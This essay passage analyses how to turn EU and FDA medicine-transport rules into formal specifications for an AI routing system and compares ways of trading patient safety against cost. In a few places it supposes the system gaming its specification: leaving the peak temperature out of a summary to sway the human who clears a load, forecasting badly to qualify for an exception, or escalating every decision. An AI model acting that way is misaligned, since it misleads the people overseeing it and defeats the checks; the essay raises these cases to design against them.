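A specification for transporting medicine starts with limits that regulators have already set, whereas designers of sepsis systems have to choose their own lactate limits. Regulators wrote the transport limits for people, who can ask what a rule is for, notice when it doesn't fit and request an exemption. A verifier can't do any of this, so the formulas have to account in advance for each rule's purpose, the cases it doesn't fit and any exemptions.

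If the shipment travels within the EU, three sets of rules matter most:

- Good distribution practice covers storage and transport between the manufacturer and the hospital or pharmacy. The current text is the European Commission's *Guidelines of 5 November 2013 on Good Distribution Practice of medicinal products* (2013). Most of its rules use the word "should", but Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, obliges wholesalers to comply with them.
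- Good manufacturing practice, or GMP, covers production, testing and the release of each batch.
- ICH Q9(R1), the 2023 revision of an international guideline, describes how companies should manage risks to quality in both manufacturing and distribution.

### Three kinds of rule

Some of these rules already refer to numbers and records. Others require someone to carry out a process, and some depend on words that call for judgement.

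| Kind | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or record | Keep the product within the temperature limits on its packaging during transport | Distribution guidelines |
| Threshold or record | Keep documents for at least five years | Distribution guidelines |
| Threshold or record | Keep batch documents until a year after the batch expires or five years after its certification, whichever is later | GMP |
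| Duty of process | Report an excursion to the distributor and the recipient, and have a procedure for investigating it | Distribution guidelines |
| Duty of process | Have a Qualified Person, a named expert with legal duties, certify each batch before its release | GMP |
| Term of judgement | After "appropriate checks" on arrival, move refrigerated products "immediately" to "appropriate" storage | Distribution guidelines |
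| Term of judgement | Match the effort and formality of risk management to the level of risk | ICH Q9(R1) |

The record-keeping rules are the easiest to translate, because a program only has to compare dates. The temperature rule is nearly as easy, but the specification has to look up the limits for each product. The range of 2 to 8°C comes from the packaging, not the distribution guidelines, and a medicines authority approved it for this product.

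To check that effort matches risk, as the ICH rule requires, a verifier has to compare at least two courses of events, for instance to confirm that a load that reached 20°C never gets less scrutiny than one that reached 8.3°C. Like the fairness rules for city and rural patients, the ICH rule is therefore a hyperproperty, which is a condition on several courses of events together rather than on each one alone.

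### Translating a temperature limit

The distribution guidelines contain two duties about temperature. The distributor must keep the product within its limits, and must also be able to demonstrate that the product was not exposed to conditions that could harm it. For the shipment, these become

G (on lorry ⇒ 2 ≤ T ≤ 8)

G (on lorry ⇒ the latest valid reading is at most 10 minutes old),

where T is the temperature of a pack. The first formula is about the true state and the second is about evidence. If the logger's battery dies for an hour while the packs sit at 5°C, the load satisfies the first and violates the second.

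Little is lost in this translation, but the writer still has to make some choices, such as the ten minutes and whether a reading of 8.04°C breaks a limit that the packaging gives in whole degrees. Even this rule, the most numerical in the guidelines, left the industry with questions. Distributors use a risk assessment of each route to decide where they need temperature controls, and ECA Academy's *GDP* notes that questions about this keep coming up. After the 2013 revision, five German trade associations sent the authorities a position paper on how to interpret the rules on temperature deviations, according to ECA Academy's *GDP Interpretation*.

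### Translating a duty to investigate

Suppose the packs do get too warm. The duties to report and investigate could become

G (excursion ⇒ F≤1h (distributor informed ∧ hospital informed))

G (excursion ⇒ (¬delivered W cleared)).

The second formula applies the earlier clearance rule from the moment of an excursion. The hour in the first formula is the writer's choice.

In Jackson's terms, the decision to clear a pack belongs to the environment, so the AI system must be able to read the variable "cleared" but not set it. The system can still influence the person who sets it. If it writes the case summary and leaves out the highest temperature reading, the person may clear a load they would otherwise have stopped, and the formula will still hold.

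The formula leaves out the investigation itself. Regulators want a competent person to think about the load, but the world model includes only that person's signature. If the system sends someone 240 cases in an eight-hour shift, they have two minutes for each, and those signatures satisfy the formula like any others. A minimum time per case wouldn't help much, because someone can look at a screen for ten minutes without thinking.

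*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a failure of human review at a pharmaceutical company. The company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations in its factories, and its quality team approved each rating. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it looked for words such as "sterile", didn't find them, and rated every deviation medium or low, though some were high risk. Each rating looked plausible to the person approving it. The company found the error only when it compared several months of ratings by site.

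This is one client's experience, reported by an adviser who sells this kind of help, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests adding a condition on the reviewers. For example, a company could mix in test cases with known answers and require the reviewers to catch at least 95% of the bad ones.

### Translating "immediately"

When the lorry reaches the cold store, staff must check the load and then move it to the cold room "immediately". A writer might turn this into a limit of 15 minutes:

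G (checks complete ⇒ F≤15min in cold room).

Suppose packs on the loading bay warm by 0.1°C a minute. A load that comes off the lorry at 7.8°C passes the 8°C limit after two minutes and can reach 9.3°C within the 15 minutes the formula allows. A load at 3°C that waits for 20 minutes violates the formula, although the packs reach only 5°C.

The writer could drop the time limit and require staff to move the load before any pack reaches 8°C. This follows the purpose of the rule more closely, but it would let staff leave the colder load on the bay for 49 minutes, which no inspector would call immediate. Requiring both the time limit and the temperature limit is safer. Neither limit allows for a second lorry arriving with a more urgent load, which staff would sensibly deal with first.

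The company also has no authority to decide what the word means. The European Commission (2014) warned in its answers to common questions about the guidelines that even its own views were not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively. A proof that the system meets the 15-minute limit therefore shows only that the system complies with the company's reading of the rule. An inspector may read the rule differently, so the specification should record who chose the 15 minutes, when and why.

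### Exceptions

Many rules have exceptions, and a formula that omits them is stricter than the law. ARIA's report describes how differences in approvals, labels and packaging often stop companies from moving stock between markets, even when the products are chemically identical. Suppose the depot's replacement packs carry labels for a neighbouring country. The ban could become

G (supplied in country j ⇒ (authorised for j ∨ exempt in j)).

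Under the Directive, a national authority may waive some labelling requirements, including the language of the label, when a medicine is in severe short supply. If the writer leaves out "exempt", the system will never send the packs, even when the authority would have granted an exemption within hours. The world model also needs an estimate of how long the authority takes to answer and an action for requesting an exemption, since without that action the policy can only wait for one.

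Another common exception allows a deviation if somebody justifies it. If a customer returns refrigerated stock, a wholesaler may resell it only with documented evidence that it stayed in its authorised conditions the whole time. After a deviation, a risk assessment has to show that the product is still sound. If the rule is written as "in range throughout, or assessed and found sound", the system has two equally good ways to comply. If an assessment costs less than cooling, a system that minimises cost will let loads get warm and order assessments.

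GMP contains a safeguard against this. Annex 16, which covers batch release, lets a Qualified Person certify a batch despite a deviation from the approved process if the deviation was *unexpected* and the product still meets its registered specifications. "Unexpected" is hard to express in a formula because it refers to what people knew beforehand. If a similar exception applied to the lorry, a forecasting system could rarely use it. At noon, the system already predicts that the load will get too warm if the driver carries on, so the excursion would not be unexpected. A formula could allow the exception only if the system's own forecast, at the time of its last decision, gave the excursion a probability below some limit. But a system could then qualify for the exception by forecasting badly, so the specification would also need to require accurate forecasts.

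Shipping during a quality review shows the opposite problem, a ban that is too broad. ARIA's report lists shipping stock while desk-based reviews are still open among the riskier responses to a shortage. A cautious writer might forbid it altogether. Under Annex 16, though, a batch that is waiting for certification may travel under quarantine to another site if the authority has approved that site for the purpose. A closer translation is

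G (¬certified ⇒ (at factory ∨ in quarantine on an approved route))

together with a ban on supplying any pack before certification. If the review takes three days and the journey two, the broad ban delays the medicine by two days. In exchange, the closer version relies on the quarantine holding. If quarantine is only a status in a database, a clerk or a faulty program can end it with one entry.

### When rules conflict

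The Directive also requires distributors, within the limits of their responsibilities, to ensure appropriate and continued supplies so that patients' needs are covered. Suppose the load gets too warm, the assessment takes three days, there are no replacement packs, and the hospital runs out at noon the next day. Then "the hospital always has stock" and "nobody delivers an uncleared pack" cannot both be true.

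A lawyer would probably conclude that the other rule takes priority over the duty to supply, because that duty has a qualifying phrase, but a verifier can report only that no policy satisfies the specification. The specification's writer therefore has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, for instance by ranking them.

A verifier can still help by searching the world model for states in which every available action breaks some rule. The company can take a list of these states to its lawyers before it uses the system. In the shipment case, the search would also show that the conflict arises only if the system waits until the packs are too warm. At noon there is no conflict, because the cold store keeps the packs within their temperature range and they reach the hospital by nine the next morning.

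### Lawful but unsafe, safe but unlawful

A single load of medicine can show both ways in which compliance and safety differ. Suppose the load reaches 8.3°C for ten minutes just before it arrives at six in the evening, and the manufacturer's data show that the medicine keeps its full potency for a week at 25°C.

One policy quarantines the load, informs everyone and waits three days for the assessment. It complies with every distribution rule in the table from the excursion onwards, but the hospital has no medicine for 54 hours. Another policy delivers the packs at once. Patients get sound medicine on time, but the system breaks the rule against delivering uncleared stock.

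The example depends on the medicine being stable enough, which the people who wrote the rule could not assume. For a less stable medicine, the same ten minutes might matter, and waiting would be right. A rule that ignores such differences will sometimes cause good medicine to be destroyed. ARIA's report notes that a deviation can lead to a total write-off even when the product is undamaged. It also cites an estimate that Europe loses €4 billion a year to waste in the vaccine cold chain, though the estimate does not separate spoiled doses from sound ones.

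The company can lawfully close much of the gap by doing the assessment earlier. Before any shipment leaves, the manufacturer's experts can approve a table of tolerable exposures, such as up to 12 hours in total between 8 and 25°C. "Cleared" then becomes true as soon as the system confirms that the load's whole history is within the table's limits. A person still makes the judgement, but only once for each product and with time to think. Someone still decides individually on each load that falls outside the limits.

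### How regulation treats cost

ARIA's description of a safety specification includes lower cost, but the law allows companies to weigh cost against safety only for some products.

The strictest wording applies to medical devices. Routing software is not normally a device, because it has no medical purpose, but the insulin and vancomycin systems described earlier would be if companies sold them for treating patients. Annex I of the EU's device regulation, Regulation 2017/745, requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", and its definition of this requirement does not mention cost. According to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risks, the phrase "as far as possible" in the earlier directives left no room for economic considerations. The 2019 edition lets a manufacturer choose among several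 policies, including "as low as reasonably practicable", but anyone selling in the EU still has to meet the regulation's wording.

"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British workplace law, where cost counts openly. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal described weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may omit a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. As a formula, the employer must adopt a measure unless

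cost > g × value of the risk it removes,

where g is greater than 1. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has not adopted a formula for setting g.

Suppose a second sensor in an insulin pump would prevent one severe episode of low glucose per 1,000 patients a year, and the manufacturer values preventing an episode at £50,000. The sensor is then worth £50 per patient a year. With g = 3, the results are as follows:

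| Yearly cost per patient | Plain cost-benefit test | Reasonably practicable | As far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | Fit it | Fit it | Fit it |
| £120 | Leave it out | Fit it | Fit it |
| £200 | Leave it out | Leave it out | Fit it |

Under the device rule, the manufacturer could leave out the sensor only for a reason such as infections at the sensor site causing more harm than the episodes the sensor prevents.

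"As far as possible" is awkward to formalise because, like "deliver as many doses as possible", it has no stopping point. A verifier could check a bounded version, in which no measure on a given list would reduce the risk further without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The result then depends on the list, and a manufacturer can bring cost back into the decision unnoticed by leaving expensive measures off.

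For medicines, ICH Q9(R1) allows companies to weigh benefits, risks and resources, and mentions benefit-cost analysis as one way to decide how far to control a risk. A distributor may therefore decide that a third logger isn't worth its price. But the legal thresholds and release duties apply regardless of cost, so the distributor can't deliver a pack that nobody has cleared in order to save money.

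### Rules for the AI system itself

Regulators are now adding rules about AI, some of which require a company to set its criteria for success before testing. The most specific is *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, wrote the draft with inspectors from the European Medicines Agency. The annex covers AI models in manufacturing that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, so it would apply to a model that inspects vials in a factory but not to one that routes lorries.

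Under the draft, an expert in the process defines acceptance criteria for the model, and the company approves them before acceptance testing starts. The company may not set these criteria below what its existing process already achieves. If dispatchers catch 90% of drifting loads in time, a comparable rule for transport would require a model to catch at least 90%. The company would first have to measure how well the dispatchers do. The rule would not establish whether 90% is safe enough.

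These criteria are weaker than a safety specification as Dalrymple and colleagues define it. The draft's examples are measures such as accuracy and sensitivity on test data, which compare a model's outputs with correct answers but do not cover what happens to patients afterwards. The draft also does not call for a world model or a proof.

The draft also excludes models that can give different outputs for the same input and models that keep learning during use. A policy that picks its actions at random would therefore not qualify, but one that always takes the most probable action could. The draft explicitly excludes large language models from critical uses.

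EMA may drop that last exclusion. Its consultation from July to October 2025 drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026), and it held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, EMA is reconsidering its position on generative AI and asking experts what safeguards might make it acceptable. Bhandari writes that EMA had expected a final text by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027. The annex was still a draft in mid-November.

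The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) takes a more general approach. It covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not uses that only improve efficiency and do not affect patients or quality. The company defines the question and the model's role, assesses the risk, and plans how to establish that the model is credible. It then carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. Riskier models should have stricter acceptance criteria, though "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation, not a requirement.

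The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In the FDA's example, a model checks the fill level of every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong decision would be serious, but the model has little influence, so the risk is medium. By the same reasoning, a model that alone decides whether a warmed load is fit for use would be high risk. If a pharmacist independently assessed every such load, the risk might fall to medium. In 2026, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the January 2025 version. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the agency also plans a supplement on software assurance for AI in drug manufacturing.

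The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to set numerical thresholds in advance. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to each system's purpose. They must also eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, another phrase that does not mention cost. AI in a medical device is high risk if an outside body must assess the device. Medicine logistics is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably would not apply to the routing system.

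The 2024 text set start dates of August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. At EMA's June 2026 meeting, Commission staff agreed to work out what the final adopted text would mean for medicines regulation.

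| Rule | Criteria fixed in advance? | Applies to the routing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Yes, approved before acceptance testing | No, manufacturing only |
| FDA draft guidance | Yes, in a recommended plan | Possibly, if it judges fitness for use in the US |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, as a legal duty for high-risk systems | Probably not |

None of these rules requires a formal specification of outcomes. A company could use such a specification to justify its acceptance criteria, but that does not mean a regulator would accept a verifier's certificate as evidence.

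Companies may also be tempted to have AI translate the regulations. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug manufacturer in Michigan. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* that the company had relied on AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate quality control. It had also failed to validate its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably makes a good product. The company explained that the AI had never told it validation was necessary, according to Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI*.

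A reviewer could check every line of an AI-written specification and still miss an omission like this. It is safer to start from the regulations, list every provision, and record beside each one either the formula that covers it or the reason it has none.

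## Combining patient safety with cost and delivery

Regulations rule out some options but often leave several to choose from. The specification must then state how far the system may trade patient safety, delivery and cost against each other. ARIA's definition puts all three in one document without ranking them.

There are four common ways to combine such goals: a weighted sum, hard constraints with cost as the objective, a lexicographic order, and a rulebook. They can give different answers for the same shipment. The figures in this table are invented:

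| Option at noon | Probability that degraded doses reach patients | Probability of late delivery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the hospital | 0.020 | 0.01 | £5,000 |
| Reroute through the cold store | 0.004 | 0.06 | £20,000 |
| Replace the packs from the depot | 0.0005 | 0.15 | £120,000 |

"Late" means after the hospital's stock runs out at noon the next day. Replacement packs are the most likely to be late because the other hospital has to agree to give them up. To keep all three options available, we assume that the manufacturer's experts have approved a short time just above 8°C, and we set aside the legal objections to planning an excursion.

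### Patient safety conflicts with itself

Even without considering cost, "put patient safety first" doesn't identify an option, because a degraded dose and a missed dose are both patient safety risks. Replacement is the option least likely to give patients a degraded dose and most likely to leave them with no dose, and the reverse is true of continuing.

The choice depends on how much worse a degraded delivery is than a late one. If they are equally bad, we can add the two probabilities, which gives 3% for continuing, 6.4% for rerouting and about 15% for replacement. Continuing is then best for patients and also the cheapest option. Rerouting is best for patients if a degraded delivery is between about 3.1 and 25.7 times as bad as a late one. Above that range, replacement is best for patients.

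A degraded delivery may well be worse than a late one. A pharmacist who runs out of a drug knows it and can borrow stock or switch patients to another drug, whereas nobody may notice that a dose has lost its potency. But a late delivery could be worse if the medicine has no substitute and a missed day is dangerous while a small loss of potency hardly matters. The writer needs clinicians to estimate the ratio of these two harms for each medicine, which they can do before anyone considers cost.

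### A weighted sum

A weighted sum puts a price on each kind of harm. The system multiplies each price by the probability of that harm, adds the cost, and picks the option with the lowest total. If a late delivery is priced at £200,000 and a degraded one at w, the totals are:

- **Continue:** 0.020w + £2,000 + £5,000 = 0.020w + £7,000
- **Reroute:** 0.004w + £12,000 + £20,000 = 0.004w + £32,000
- **Replace:** 0.0005w + £30,000 + £120,000 = 0.0005w + £150,000

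Continuing has the lowest total until w reaches about £1.56 million, the point at which 0.016w equals the £25,000 difference in the fixed amounts. Rerouting then has the lowest total until w reaches about £33.7 million, and replacement has the lowest total above that.

This method always gives an answer, and anyone can see the prices and argue about them. If a company uses the same prices for every shipment, it also spends its money where it prevents the most harm.

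The main objection is that the method lets a large enough financial penalty outweigh harm to patients. Suppose a degraded delivery is priced at £3 million. The totals are £67,000 for continuing and £44,000 for rerouting, so the lorry goes to the cold store. If the hospital's contract then adds an £800,000 penalty for lateness, and the company includes it in the price of a late delivery, the totals become £75,000 for continuing and £92,000 for rerouting. The lorry now continues, so the penalty has made patients five times as likely to get degraded doses.

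The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about training. An agent penalized 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere.

The company could base the price of lateness only on harm to patients, leaving out contractual penalties. That would fix this example, but a large enough saving can still outweigh any harm with a finite price. Under the original contract, the lorry would also continue if the cold store raised its fee by more than £23,000.

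### Hard constraints, with cost as the objective

A hard constraint removes that possibility, because an option that breaks it is unacceptable however much it saves. The usual mathematical form is a constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe as the prevalent framework for safe reinforcement learning. It keeps one quantity as the objective and sets limits on the expected totals of others. For the shipment, the problem might be

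minimise cost(π), subject to degraded(π) ≤ 0.005 and late(π) ≤ 0.10,

where π is the policy. Continuing breaks the limit on degraded deliveries and replacement breaks the limit on lateness, so only rerouting is left. If the first limit were 0.02, continuing would also pass and would win because it is cheaper. If the first limit were 0.001, none of the options would pass.

The theory also allows policies that choose at random, and here a random policy can cost less and still meet the limit. Suppose the system sends one lorry in 16, chosen at random, straight on and reroutes the rest. The probability of a degraded delivery is then 0.020/16 + 0.004 × 15/16 = 0.005, exactly at the limit, and the average cost falls from £20,000 to about £19,060. Some patients would face five times the risk of others so that the company could save an average of about £940 a trip. If the writer finds that unacceptable,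 the specification has to apply the limit to each decision, not to the average over many.

Critics also say that a limit is merely a hidden price. To meet the limit of 0.005, the company must spend £15,000 more than continuing would cost. This lowers the probability of a degraded delivery by 0.016, which works out to £937,500 for each degraded delivery avoided. Many programs solve constrained problems by searching for this price, called a Lagrange multiplier. They start with some price on each constrained quantity, find the best policy at those prices, then raise the price for any constraint the policy breaks and lower it for any constraint met with room to spare. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the "price" of violating a constraint.

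The company can answer this criticism by calculating the hidden price and publishing it. Suppose another product's limit on degraded deliveries is so strict that the company must replace packs when rerouting would otherwise be enough. Replacement costs an extra £100,000 and lowers the probability of a degraded delivery by 0.0035, so the company spends about £28.6 million for each one avoided. It could prevent about 30 times as many by spending the same money on rerouting lorries that now continue. The difference may be justified, for instance if the second product treats a deadlier disease, but people need to see both prices to know that there is a difference to question.

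Sometimes the right limit is unknown, for instance because evidence on how much lost potency patients can tolerate is still incomplete. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) analyses systems that have to learn such limits while operating. Assuming the strictest plausible limit leads to fewer violations but worse performance than assuming the most lenient one.

### A lexicographic order

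A lexicographic order ranks the goals. The system compares options on the top goal and uses the next goal only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

If quality comes first, replacement is the best option because it has the lowest probability of a degraded delivery (0.0005). If availability comes first, continuing is best because it has the lowest probability of a late delivery (0.01). Rerouting, the compromise, is not chosen under either order. Cost doesn't affect either choice because no two options tie on the top-ranked goal.

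Calculated probabilities almost never tie, so the goals below the top one usually don't affect the choice. Suppose the depot could send the packs by private plane for £1 million, with a 0.00049 probability of a degraded delivery. With quality first, the plane would rank above the ordinary replacement. It would prevent one degraded delivery in every 100,000 shipments, at a cost of £88 billion per degraded delivery prevented. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to five decimal places, so an error in the world model could easily determine the result.

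### A rulebook

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule is any function that gives each outcome a number, zero or higher, for how badly it violates a requirement. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a partial ranking, in which one rule may be above another, level with it, or not comparable to it.

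Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. When the rules are ranked in a single list with no ties, this is the lexicographic order.

Censi and colleagues advise planning for violations when writing each rule. If a speed limit scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach, a car that has to speed gets the same score however long it speeds, so they suggest scoring the time spent above the limit. Similarly, once one pack of medicine has passed 8°C, a yes-or-no rule gives the same score whether or not the system saves the other 399. A rule that counts spoiled packs gives a better score for each one saved.

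The shipment rulebook could rank degraded deliveries and late deliveries above cost, without ranking those two against each other. Switching from any of the three options to another then improves either degraded or late deliveries and worsens the other, and no higher rule can compensate for the worsening. No option is better than another, so the rulebook permits all three.

Censi and colleagues consider this a strength, because a partial ranking leaves designers free to settle details that nobody else cares about. In the shipment case, though, the unsettled detail is whether patients risk a bad dose or no dose. The writer can settle it by ranking one rule above the other, which reproduces one of the lexicographic results, or by ranking the two rules equally and merging them into a weighted sum. If a degraded delivery counts ten times as much as a late one, the scores are 0.21 for continuing,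 0.10 for rerouting and 0.155 for replacement, so rerouting wins with the lowest score.

Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others in a rulebook never reverses an existing preference. A company could therefore take a patient-safety rulebook written by others and add its own cost rule at the bottom.

### Tolerances

The original rulebooks compare outcomes that have already happened, but a routing system has to choose among probabilities. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends them by giving each rule a measure of risk and a tolerance. The rule then counts only the excess,

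max(risk − tolerance, 0),

so all options within the tolerance tie, and lower rules can decide between them. This also answers the objection that a tiny safety gain outweighs any cost. With a tolerance of 0.005, the plane and the ordinary replacement tie on quality.

Suppose the shipment's tolerances are 0.005 for degraded deliveries and 0.10 for lateness. Continuing exceeds the first by 0.015, replacement exceeds the second by 0.05, and rerouting exceeds neither. Rerouting is now better than both, even though nobody has ranked quality against availability. If the tolerance for degraded deliveries is tightened to 0.001, rerouting still beats continuing. But rerouting then exceeds that tolerance by 0.003, and replacement still exceeds the lateness tolerance by 0.05, so the rulebook permits either rerouting or replacement and a person can choose.

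| Method | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with lateness at £200,000 | Degraded delivery below about £1.56m | Continue |
| | Between about £1.56m and £33.7m | Reroute |
| | Above about £33.7m | Replace |
| Hard constraints, no random choices | Limits of 0.005 and 0.10 | Reroute |
| | Limits of 0.001 and 0.10 | No option |
| Lexicographic order | Quality first | Replace |
| | Availability first | Continue |
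| Rulebook, quality and availability unranked | No tolerances | Any of the three |
| | Tolerances of 0.005 and 0.10 | Reroute |
| | Tolerances of 0.001 and 0.10 | Reroute or replace |

The tolerance has to be a fixed level, because ignoring small differences between options can make the ranking circular. For example, if a specification ignored differences below 0.017 in the probability of a degraded delivery, continuing and rerouting would tie on quality, and continuing would win on lateness. Rerouting would beat replacement in the same way. But continuing and replacement differ by 0.0195, so replacement would beat continuing on quality. Wongpiromsarn proves that tolerances set at a fixed level never produce circular rankings.

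Tolerances bring back the problem of hidden trade-offs, because much depends on where someone sets them. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a self-driving car approaches pedestrians at 15 metres a second. If it keeps its speed, the probability of hitting someone is 0.001. If it slows gently, a collision would be less severe, but the probability rises to 0.01 because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross. The car can avoid a collision altogether by braking to a halt or moving a metre out of its lane, but either action breaks a lower-priority rule.

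Keeping speed is best if the tolerance allows a collision probability of 0.001, but under any stricter tolerance the car should stop or move over. Slowing gently can also be best if the rule is based only on the worst possible impact and the tolerance lies between the two impact severities. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no manoeuvre is best under every reasonable setting.

### When no option meets the limits

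With limits of 0.001 on degraded deliveries and 0.10 on lateness, the shipment specification is infeasible: no policy satisfies it, even one that makes random choices. To bring degraded deliveries down to 0.001, the system would have to choose replacement at least six times out of seven, and lateness would then be at least 0.137. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the standard theory assumes this situation does not occur.

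If a program finds no acceptable policy, one may still exist. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two causes of infeasibility: badly designed constraints and imperfect solving. Only badly designed constraints call for a change to the specification.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hidden infeasibility" for cases where both the data and the objective leave out a critical real-world constraint. If the cold store has no free space after two o'clock but the world model doesn't include this, a verifier will approve a policy that nobody can carry out.

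One remedy is to choose the option that violates the limits least. Censi and colleagues build this into rulebooks, which have "no concept of infeasibility", because a car with only bad options must still take the least bad one. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm that works down a ranked list of rules. At each rule, it keeps the remaining policies that are within the rule's tolerance or, if none are, those that exceed it least. Wongpiromsarn tested it on a simulated motorway merge with rules on collisions, headway and comfort. For the shipment with tolerances of 0.001 and 0.10, the algorithm would choose replacement if quality ranked first and rerouting if availability did.

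When nobody has ranked the limits, the "least" violation needs a definition. *A relaxation technique to ensure feasibility in stochastic control* (2016) first loosens the limits as little as possible, then minimises cost within the looser limits. If the original limits are feasible, they stay unchanged. The user chooses the function that measures the loosening, and this choice can determine the outcome. Rerouting exceeds the quality limit by 0.003, or 300%, while replacement exceeds the lateness limit by 0.05, or 50%. Rerouting is therefore the smaller violation in absolute terms but the larger one in proportion to the limits.

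Other methods help people revise the limits. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a solver that, when it finds no solution, shows in which direction to relax the limits. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which is about prediction rather than safety, relaxes limits until the benefit of relaxing them further no longer exceeds a chosen penalty, which is again a price.

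The least bad option still breaks the specification. If the certificate doesn't record the violation, a hospital could mistake a forced choice for an approved one.

The system can also hand the decision to a person. ARIA's plan for full automation includes escalation in critical or highly uncertain situations and a human override at all times. Escalation suits the shipment because a pharmacist might know that the hospital has a substitute drug that the model leaves out. But the load keeps warming while the system waits, so the specification needs a deadline for the answer and a safe action to take in the meantime, such as driving towards the cold store. It should also limit how often the system may escalate, because otherwise the system could avoid breaking any rule by referring every decision to a person.

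### What a single reward cannot express

Developers usually train AI systems with a single reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can represent only one of these ways of combining goals, the weighted sum.

Some systems have several reward functions, for instance one for quality and one for cost, and a rule that combines them into a ranking of all policies. It has been proved that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can produce the same ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also produces it. No single reward can therefore express a lexicographic order, except in degenerate cases such as two goals that always agree. The same is true of a goal with a hard constraint, unless every policy meets the limit, none can exceed it, or the two goals rank policies identically.

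The shipment example shows why this is true for hard constraints. Suppose that some reward gives the right ranking when the objective is cost and the limit on degraded deliveries is 0.005.

1. The policy that sends one lorry in 16 straight on meets the limit and costs less than always rerouting, so it must have a higher expected reward.
2. Its expected reward is an average of the rewards for continuing and for rerouting. It can exceed the reward for rerouting only if continuing has a higher reward than rerouting.
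3. But continuing breaks the limit and rerouting doesn't, so continuing must have a lower reward. This is a contradiction, so no such reward exists.

A lexicographic order that puts quality first fails for a simpler reason. No finite price on degraded deliveries can reproduce it, because the price would have to be high enough to justify the plane, at £88 billion per degraded delivery avoided, and also any other option someone might invent with a smaller gain at a higher cost.

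The theorem is about the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. Skalse and Abate point out that a suitable reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. A developer who already knows that rerouting is right can therefore make it optimal by setting a price of £5 million per degraded delivery. But in complex environments, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. And if costs change, the old price may lead to the wrong choice, while the limit would still mean the same thing.

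They prove related results for two other kinds of goal:

- **Caution about large losses.** A company might prefer to lose four packs on every trip than all 400 on one trip in a hundred, although the average is the same. In general, no single reward can turn a total into a risk-averse score of this kind, though a developer may be able to construct one for a particular environment whose details are known.
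- **Keeping options open.** "The lorry must always be *able* to reach a cold store within an hour" is about what could happen, not what does. A developer with a complete road map can write a reward for that map, but no single reward works for every map.

Developers can still train systems for such goals. Skalse and Abate list algorithms for lexicographic and constrained objectives. A safety specification, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, also avoids the problem because it scores a whole policy directly and can compare its probabilities with limits.

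### Sharing scarce stock between patients

The table covers only the patients at the lorry's hospital. Taking the depot's packs raises the risk of a shortage at the hospital they were meant for, so replacement looks better in the table than it is. For shortages, ARIA proposes that the system estimate the disruption each action causes elsewhere in the network and avoid "disproportionate harm" to particular places or groups of patients.

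Narrowing the gap between groups can leave more patients without a dose overall. Suppose there are too few packs for a city hospital with 300 patients and a rural one with 100, and there are two ways to share them:

| | Risk of a missed dose, city | Risk of a missed dose, rural | Expected number of patients who miss a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2% | 12% | 18 |
| Plan B | 8% | 8% | 32 |

Plan A is better if the goal is to minimise the total. Plan B is better if the goal is to protect whoever is worst off, and it is the only plan that meets a 10% limit for each patient. Equal risk results in 14 more missed doses on average, and a ban on disproportionate harm doesn't specify whether that increase is acceptable.

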